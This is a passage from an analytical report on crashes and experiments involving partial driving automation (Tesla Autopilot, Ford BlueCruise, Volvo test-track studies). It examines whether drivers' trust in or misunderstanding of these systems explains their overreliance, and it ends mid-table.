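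NHTSA used crash records, vehicle tests, published research and the judgement of human factors specialists to infer what drivers expected. It reports no interviews with drivers about what they had thought the car would do. The frontal crashes are good evidence that many drivers relied on Autopilot too much, but weaker evidence of what those drivers believed, since the Mountain View driver relied on it at a place where he knew it had gone wrong.

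Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, but it did not formally accept that drivers misunderstood the system. In December 2023 it recalled all of the roughly two million affected cars to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA later closed its investigation and opened another the same day to find out whether the remedy worked.

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", writing that it suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to "overly trust the automation". Other manufacturers generally choose words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver is still involved. Tesla also risked a halt to its California sales over its marketing of the name, though Claims Journal (2026) reports that it avoided one.

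The criticism of the name is plausible, but it is an expert judgement, and NHTSA did not measure the name's effect. The name is reasonably accurate in a technical sense, because autopilots on ships and aircraft also need constant supervision, as the groundings and the Asiana crash show. Ship's officers know this from their work, but car buyers may know the word only from films. A more modest name also would not change owners' daily experience of how well the car steers.

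Concern about drivers' understanding extends beyond Tesla. The NTSB wrote in 2017 that the designers of partial automation understand its limits but "the driving public may not", and cited research showing gaps in drivers' knowledge. In *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, called on NHTSA to improve consumers' understanding of what these systems can and cannot do.

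### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. According to Claims Journal, he bent down to look for it and drove through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Its occupants, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo survived.

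McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Tesla blamed the driver, as it had in earlier cases. That argument had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes Benavides as the first such case with a victim outside the car. The judge, Beth Bloom, largely rejected Tesla's argument in a 70-page opinion and let the main defect claims go to trial.

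In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. It reports that the jury found Tesla's design and introduction of Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible.

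Like the NTSB in the Williston case, the jury blamed an inattentive driver first and then a design that allowed the inattention. But the verdict does not establish that McGee misunderstood Autopilot, because a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for weak monitoring, or for letting people use a system on unsuitable roads, even if the driver knew the system's limits. People also reach for dropped phones in cars without automation. Autopilot may have made McGee more willing to keep looking for his, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second.

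Tesla soon asked the judge to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July several outside parties filed briefs on Tesla's side:

- Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they ask it otherwise to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only the $42.6 million that Tesla owes.
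- The legal group behind Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.
- Business groups object to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", as U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) puts it.

NHTSA's comparison somewhat weakens the business groups' argument, because NHTSA found that Tesla's driver monitoring was weak for such a permissive system. But the comparison was published in 2024, so it does not establish what was standard when Tesla built a 2019 car. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

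### Katy, Texas: a driver who overrode the system

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is more capable than Autopilot but still a Level 2 system. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that he told investigators the car was in self-driving mode, but Tesla said he had overridden it.

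The recorded data support Tesla on this point. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%. The street had a 30 mph speed limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit the house at more than 70 mph.

The crash does not easily fit the Delft claim, because the driver produced the speed himself by pressing the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". If he passed out, his trust in the system and his understanding of it do not explain why he failed to brake. If he pressed the pedal on purpose because he found the system too cautious, he did not trust it to set the speed.

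The claim would apply if he believed that the car would still brake or turn for him with the accelerator fully down, much as the Asiana captain expected the autothrottle to protect him. No public evidence shows that he believed this. He faces a manslaughter charge, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The case also shows why it is risky to count every crash with automation switched on as evidence of overtrust. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen deaths. Such a total can include crashes in which the driver was looking away, the driver had overridden the system, or the system was not on.

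## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes in 2024

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es each drove into a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), one in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 and the other in Philadelphia eight days later. The crashes killed three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

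Ford had built in two safeguards like those the NTSB had urged on other carmakers after the earlier Autopilot crashes. The hands-free mode worked only on roads Ford had selected, and a camera checked where the driver was looking. The San Antonio crash fits poorly with the Delft claim, because the NTSB concluded that the driver understood the system but still relied on it too much.

### A limit the manual left out

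BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Its hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph in Blue Zones, Ford's name for limited-access highways with detailed maps. On most other roads with clear lane markings, drivers can use a mode that requires their hands on the wheel. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to watch the road in both modes.

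Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the Ford was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), even if the sensors had detected the vehicle. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. The rule therefore covers a broken-down car that is already standing in the lane when it comes into range, but not a car that the sensors have tracked as it brakes to a halt in a queue.

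Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports, and the software can mistake these for stationary vehicles. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may cause a crash behind it.

Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stationary vehicle it meets in its lane. If its software mistook only one in 1,000 of those signs and bridges for a vehicle, the car would still brake for nothing ten times for each time it braked for a real obstacle.

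High speed makes this worse because the car has to start braking further from an obstacle. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs under 70 metres to stop from 45 mph but nearly 190 metres from 75 mph. Ford said its sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object at long range.

The Mach-E also had automatic emergency braking, which is separate from the cruise control and has no 65 mph cut-off. It brakes only when the camera and radar together identify a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at highway speed in the dark.

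A driver could not have learned all this from the manual. It warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention the 65 mph rule. It also said the emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, but that darkness and other conditions could reduce its performance. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting".

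### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

The San Antonio driver, a 44-year-old man, was heading home to Houston at 9:48 pm and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds. Neither the Ford driver nor a witness remembered seeing lights on the Honda. But police video taken after the crash showed its tail lights on and a hazard light flashing, and laboratory tests indicated that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

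The witness had come up behind the Honda in another car and changed lanes to avoid it. She estimated that the Ford hit it 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that her car had not blocked the Ford driver's view of the Honda.

The monitoring system twice warned the driver to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each warning meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. He was therefore looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view and for the next four seconds. There is little record of the following three seconds, but the system recorded the last five seconds before impact every fifth of a second. The distances here assume a constant speed.

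| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

In its factual account, the NTSB states that he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total during these five seconds, but in its analysis it puts the total at about 1 second. The separate glances add up to 1 second, so 0.4 seconds is probably the longest single glance, wrongly given as the total.

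The NTSB's statement that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds also needs a small correction. This total adds the 4 seconds in the table to two periods of 5 to 8 seconds each before the warnings. But the first of those periods had almost ended by 30 seconds before impact, so the total applies to the last 34 to 37 seconds. In the last 30 seconds, the data show that the driver looked away for at least 10 seconds.

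The warning 8 seconds before impact came early enough for the driver to stop in time. The Honda was then about 270 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped the Ford in about 80 metres. A driver who looked up and kept watching the road would have had more than five seconds to recognise the danger and react.

Brief glances were much less useful, because at night a driver recognises a stationary car mainly by seeing it grow larger. During the glance that began 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda's apparent size grew by only about an eighth. By the end of the next glance, it was too late to stop. Drivers also find unexpected hazards harder to spot. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people saw road scenes briefly and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

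### Why the monitoring system classed him as attentive

The monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, because of how Ford had defined distraction.

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the software assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windshield, the centre screen or the instruments. Only a gaze at the windshield counts as looking at the road. A driver who looks anywhere else for five seconds gets a warning. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the warnings become more urgent, and finally the car brakes to walking pace or a complete stop.

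The five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a look at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres between glances.

The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 80% of the last five seconds before the crash, but no glance lasted more than 1.6 seconds, which is within the two-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices. The danger was that he spent so little time looking at the road between glances, which Ford's system did not measure. European safety ratings already require systems to add up repeated glances.

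### What the driver understood

The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor in the San Antonio crash. It cited "evidence that the driver understood the BlueCruise system's functionality and limitations" and concluded that he disengaged from driving because of overreliance and complacency.

The NTSB's evidence for this is that he had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and had shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford's representatives about two weeks after the crash. The NTSB does not say how he showed this knowledge, or how many of the miles he had driven with BlueCruise on. His lawyer declined its requests for an interview.

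The car's data add a little support. In a ten-minute recording that ended five and a half minutes before the crash, BlueCruise switched twice from hands-free to the mode that requires hands on the wheel. Both times, the driver put his hands back on the wheel within two seconds of the prompt. He evidently knew what the prompt meant and how the two modes differed.

None of this shows that he knew about the 65 mph rule, and he probably could not have worked it out from driving. Anyone who uses BlueCruise in heavy traffic sees it repeatedly slow down and stop behind other cars. The rule does not apply to those cars, because the sensors have detected them moving, but the driver sees only that BlueCruise stops for stationary traffic. Thousands of miles of such experience could strengthen a false belief, much as the demonstration of "wakeup" did for the captain of Asiana 214.

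The San Antonio driver might have learned of this limit from other owners. In an online forum discussion, *US to probe Texas fatal crash*, a Mach-E owner wrote that BlueCruise could not detect a stopped vehicle in time at 70 mph, "as explained in the manual". This seems to conflict with the NTSB's reading of the manual, though the owner may have meant a more general warning. The San Antonio driver posted on the same forum after the crash, but there is no evidence that he had read about this limit there beforehand.

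It is also uncertain whether the rule affected the outcome. If the sensors missed the Honda, the cruise control would have kept its speed with or without the rule. The part of the car that should have recorded whether they detected it saved nothing from the crash.

More importantly, the driver could have avoided the crash without knowing the rule. He only needed to watch the road, which the car had reminded him to do twice in half a minute. Knowing the rule would not have helped him decide when to look up, either. The drivers in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* could cut back on their side task when they saw a difficult situation coming, but a stopped car in the lane may appear anywhere. A driver who knew the rule would therefore have had to watch the road all the time above 65 mph, which the manual already required.

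Knowing that the car would not brake for a broken-down vehicle might still have made the driver more cautious, because people may take a specific fact like this more seriously than a general instruction to pay attention. This is plausible, but nothing in the San Antonio evidence tests it.

The evidence for high trust is better. Someone steering by hand may well glance at a navigation screen for a second and a half, but is unlikely to look away for five seconds at a time at 75 mph. The driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and he did not remember any warnings. If he was sincere, he was mistaken about his own attention, and knowing more about BlueCruise would not have corrected that.

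The San Antonio crash is therefore evidence against any version of the Delft claim that says drivers rely too much on automation only when they do not know what they are supposed to do. It is compatible with a narrower version about ignorance of the system's specific limits, since the driver probably did not know the limit that mattered most on that road. But it gives that version little support, because he ignored a more basic rule that would have protected him.

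### How far the finding extends

The NTSB also states more broadly that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in any of its earlier investigations of Level 2 systems. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the NTSB says in the same report that it could not establish how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise. The statement also conflicts with the NTSB's 2017 conclusion that the Williston driver did not understand Autopilot's limits.

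The report also cites a survey of owners by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) that points to widespread misunderstanding. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12% and 52% of owners were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving.

Advertising may encourage such beliefs. Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026) describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to children in the back. Nobody has shown that either BlueCruise driver saw the commercial.

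The NTSB's explanation of how familiarity can lead to overreliance is more convincing than its broad statement. Drivers update their mental model of a system as they use it, and they learn that it works well on, for example, a straight road with little traffic. This is usually true, so they stop watching, and eventually they meet a situation the system cannot handle. Bainbridge's argument about long runs of faultless operation leads to the same conclusion.

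Drivers can also learn to get around the monitoring. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy cited research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in which to do other things. These drivers came to understand one part of the automation better and used that knowledge to pay less attention.

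Homendy also said that she often uses the adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids its lane centring, because "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted." She presumably understands these systems better than most drivers, but she does not expect that knowledge to keep her attentive.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a phone

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024 on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and both of the other drivers died.

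The crash has so many possible causes that it reveals little about trust:

- **Alcohol.** The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis.
- **Speed.** She was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away. After allowing for hard braking, this leaves about 2.6 seconds to react at 72 mph, but 6.5 seconds at the limit of 45 mph.
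- **Traffic.** A car ahead of her swerved around the Elantra at the last moment, and may have hidden it until then.
- **Phone use.** A photograph from the monitoring camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

She had last switched to hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. A minute later she received one warning for looking away. For the last five seconds, the system classified her with high confidence as attentive, because her face and eyes pointed towards the windshield.

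Investigators tested whether a phone could have caused this. They seated a man in another Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph, and asked him to look at various points, with and without a phone in his hands. The system correctly classed his gaze as off the road when he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, but it classed his gaze as on the road when he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see what is between the wheel and the windshield.

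The NTSB inferred from the position of her phone and the earlier warning that she was relying too much on BlueCruise. It thought she had probably held the phone there to avoid warnings. She may have, but it is also a convenient place to hold a phone. Alcohol makes people slower to react and more willing to take risks in any car, so her behaviour may be weak evidence of what she believed BlueCruise could do. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which is some evidence that she thought it could drive itself, but she may just have been using a loose name for BlueCruise.

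The 65 mph rule probably made little difference here. This car did record what its sensors detected. They first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when the car was about 15 metres away. The system's confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5.

The Republic reported in March 2026 that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date.

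### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB addressed two of its six new recommendations to Ford. It asked the company to make its monitoring system add up short distractions and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also asked Ford to let BlueCruise work only with emergency braking switched on, and to limit speeding more tightly. Drivers could turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and even the optional feature that adapts the car's speed to the speed limit allowed them to exceed it by 20 mph.

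The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and to require that these cars record how the systems behave and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. Manufacturers' reports to NHTSA are therefore a poor guide to how common such crashes are. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla, whose cars send crash data automatically, reported 2,439 incidents and Ford reported 35.

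In the remaining recommendation, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems. None of the six recommendations is about explaining the 65 mph rule to drivers or improving the manual. This fits the NTSB's view that expecting drivers to understand such limits "is not an effective safety strategy". It was writing about drivers who choose to speed while using BlueCruise and would have to judge how well emergency braking works at night and at high speed, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a rule that the manual leaves out.

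Better automatic emergency braking would help regardless of how well the driver understands the automation. A 2024 NHTSA standard requires most new cars from September 2029 to be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness, and to at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that such braking could have cut the impact speed in San Antonio from 74 mph to about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, this would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

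Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reported for CNN in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Boeing had defended the 777's autothrottle in much the same way. Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which concern the design. The NTSB listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, and Ford's weak control of speed as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash.

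Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" in its reply, according to ArcaMax. This is true of the Ford driver in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, the police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, but the man in the stationary Honda had alcohol in his blood.

Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise and would review the recommendations. Homendy (2026) formally sent the recommendations in April. Ford appears not to have recalled BlueCruise or published a fuller response by early December 2026.

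## Experiments on trust and late reactions

The driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash spent most of the last five seconds looking away from the road. Test-track experiments at Volvo Cars suggest that some drivers would crash even while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise an automated car for half an hour before it approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, and 15 of those 21 had not looked away from the road in the last five seconds.

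### The car, the instructions and the obstacle

The participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. They sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 with experimental software that steered and kept a constant distance behind a robot-controlled car, mostly at 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag.

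Drivers could glimpse the object while rounding a curve, 14 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid it until swerving away about three seconds before impact. At 70 km/h, a car covers 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 27 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who waited for the swerve had roughly 1.6 seconds to start braking. Drivers could also steer around the object.

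Victor and colleagues ran three experiments, with more preparation each time. In the first, they told 30 drivers that the car was "designed to be capable of driving itself during the whole drive", but asked them to supervise it. More than a third of these drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The car braked by itself, so nobody could crash, and the 28% does not include these drivers. Only one of them had begun to steer before the car braked, but this is limited evidence of late reactions because the car braked about one second after the obstacle came back into view.

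In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility for safety. They also received a warning message if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

In the third experiment, 60 drivers took a 30-minute class, usually one day to two weeks before the drive. The class explained that the car cannot detect objects on the road and included a video of a situation where the driver has to brake or steer around one. Half of these drivers also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

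| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Dummy car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Dummy car | 15 | 5 (33%) |

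As intended, drivers who received the reminders looked at the road more shortly before the obstacle, 93% of the time compared with 76% in the first experiment. But the hands-on-wheel reminders did not reduce crashes, and seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite them had their hands on the wheel. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, though with only 15 drivers per group, the experiment could only have detected a very large difference.

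These drivers did not realise in time that they had to act, and 11 of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said so. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver must both see the hazard and correctly predict whether the car will deal with it. A driver who waits a second or two to find out uses up the time available for braking.

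Inattention still played some part. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not.

The test track may also have made people more passive than they would be in traffic. Two staff members rode in the car, and some drivers remarked that hitting the object would probably have been harmless. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. The experiments also had no group that drove without automation, so they cannot show how many drivers of ordinary cars would have hit an obstacle that reappeared three seconds ahead. Avoiding the obstacle was possible, since 55 drivers did so.

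### What the trust ratings mean

After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 6.24 among those who crashed and 3.84 among those who did not. In the interviews, trust in the car was the main reason drivers gave for acting late or not at all.

High trust did not always lead to a crash. The trust ratings of the drivers who avoided the obstacle varied so widely that some must have been 6 or 7.

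The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had done, as well as the attitude that led them to do it. Someone who has just sat still while the car hit a rubbish bag can naturally explain this by reporting high trust, and someone who grabbed the wheel has equally good reason to report low trust.

The wording matters even more for the Delft claim. Anyone who trusted this car to handle an object in its lane wrongly believed that it would brake or steer for the object. High trust and poor understanding are almost the same thing for that question, so the ratings cannot show whether either would have been harmless without the other.

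The drivers in the third experiment had learned about the relevant limit in class, but some evidently did not apply what they had learned, like the pilots with inert knowledge in Sarter and Woods's experiment. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during a smooth drive can override what people learned beforehand. One driver said they trusted the car because it had braked for the car in front the whole time and had made no errors.

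### Why people stop watching

The long glances away from the road in the first Volvo experiment fit a pattern that psychologists had already produced with simulated aircraft. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. They also had to catch the faults that the automation missed.

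The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at catching faults that the automation missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 people. Four gauges produced 16 faults every ten minutes. The automation corrected 14 of them when its reliability was high (87.5%) and nine when it was low (56.25%), and people had ten seconds to correct each remaining fault. After 40 minutes, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved,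 but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant reliability was high or low. People whose automation missed seven of every 16 faults can hardly have thought it was excellent, and the researchers had told everyone that it was not completely reliable. Overtrust is therefore a poor explanation for their lapses. The researchers' explanation was that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first meet it, and stop questioning that idea if the device keeps behaving the same way. The researchers inferred complacency from the missed faults and reported no ratings of trust.

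The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers had asked participants to focus on the target and the fuel. All the groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the difference between them, but it may explain why detection was poor. When monitoring was the only task, people in the 1993 study caught the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The drivers in the first Volvo experiment also had little else to do, but they still looked away. A likely reason for the difference is that the simulated aircraft produced a fault about every 40 seconds, while the Volvo drivers had seen nothing go wrong for half an hour.

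Real transport automation fails far less often than one time in eight. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) therefore tested more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system and when the displays required more thought.

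As reliability rose in these studies, trust rose and monitoring got worse. This does not establish that trust caused the poor monitoring, because reliability could have affected both separately. A person may stop checking a display just because checking it has never revealed a fault. Comparing people with each other helps a little to separate these explanations. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a doctoral thesis with a very similar pair of studies, reports that operators who trusted automation more, had more confidence in it and used it more often monitored less well overall.

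Watching reliable equipment less closely can also be sensible. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, 2012) gave engineering students a similar flight task with an alarm that missed between one and five of every 16 faults. Students with the least reliable alarm caught 75% of the faults it missed, while those with the most reliable alarm caught 51%. The differences in detection were not statistically significant, and the second figure is based on only 39 missed faults. Eye-tracking gave this pattern some support. Students with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, while those with the least reliable alarm looked at them about as much as students who had no alarm.

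An alarm that detects 15 of 16 faults and a person who catches half of the rest together detect about 97% of faults. The least reliable alarm and its more watchful users detected about 92%. The students with the better alarm also had more attention to spare for the other tasks. This trade-off between watching for faults and attending to other tasks goes wrong when one of the few missed events is far more serious than the others, as it is on a motorway or an approach to a runway.

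### Weaker evidence about trust

If trust slows people down, those who trust automation more should react later when it fails. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite several driving studies in support. Payre and colleagues (2016), who also varied training, found that drivers with higher trust took longer to regain manual control in an emergency. Xiong and colleagues (2012) found that the drivers who used adaptive cruise control in the riskiest way had relatively high trust and responded later to critical events. However, people who like taking risks may respond late in any car, which could also explain the second result.

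Other results cited in the Delft review support the claim less. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) found no significant link between drivers' trust in the reliability of an automated car and how often they looked at latent hazards. A latent hazard is a place from which danger could emerge, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. If high trust generally made drivers less watchful, those with more trust should have looked at such places less often. The result does not rule out a small effect, and it concerns anticipation, so trusting drivers might still have reacted late to a visible danger.

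In records from tests of automated cars on Californian roads, Dixit and colleagues (2016) found that the further a car had travelled, the longer its driver took to react. They interpreted this as a sign that trust grows with use. But they did not measure trust, and the correlation could have arisen even if trust had stayed constant. Test drivers may get bored or tired as they cover more kilometres. The later problems may also have been less urgent because engineers had improved the software, so that drivers could safely react more slowly.

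### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments that measure trust over time show that it can change quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people make three 15-minute drives in a simulator with Level 3 automation. Participants could watch YouTube videos during the drives. The researchers asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment.

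The second drive was riskier than the first, with heavy rain, slight swerves and a threat to withhold half of the participants' pay if they drove badly, although everyone was later paid in full. Participants reported lower trust on this drive, watched the road more and took over more often. They responded sensibly to the risk, although nobody had told them about the system's limits.

On the third drive the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell at once and then recovered fully over time. Monitoring increased at once but dropped again as soon as the swerving stopped. So for a while people apparently trusted the car less than before without watching it more closely, which is hard to explain if trust alone determines monitoring. The recovery of trust also fits the second Volvo experiment, in which five drivers hit an obstacle even though the car had drifted out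 of its lane 15 minutes earlier. Victor and colleagues had suggested that trust might have returned in the meantime.

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, tested 72 people in a simulated Level 3 car and analysed the answers of 50, all aged 19 to 39. Each person made four drives of about five minutes. On every drive the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, with a safety margin of 3.5 seconds instead of more than 7. On two drives a message told the driver to brake when the gap became too small, and on the other two the car gave no warning. Traffic was light or heavy.

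| Average trust after the drive (1–7) | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| With warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| Without warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

A failure without a warning reduced trust most, and heavy traffic reduced trust only when there was a warning. Over the session, the share of people who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%. In the cruise control experiment in the first section, by contrast, a failure did not change trust. One plausible reason for the difference is that the drivers whose trust fell experienced a failure on every drive.

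Correa-Jullian and colleagues report the effect of failures on trust, which is the reverse of the effect in the Delft claim. Despite its title, the paper does not test whether trust makes drivers react late. It recorded how drivers responded, but left reaction times and crashes for later analysis. Both effects can operate at once. A driver who has just had a narrow escape may report low trust because of it, so a simple correlation between narrow escapes and trust would not show which came first.

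### Questionnaires, gaze and behaviour

These studies measured trust in quite different ways, and some did not measure it at all.

| Study | Evidence of trust | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
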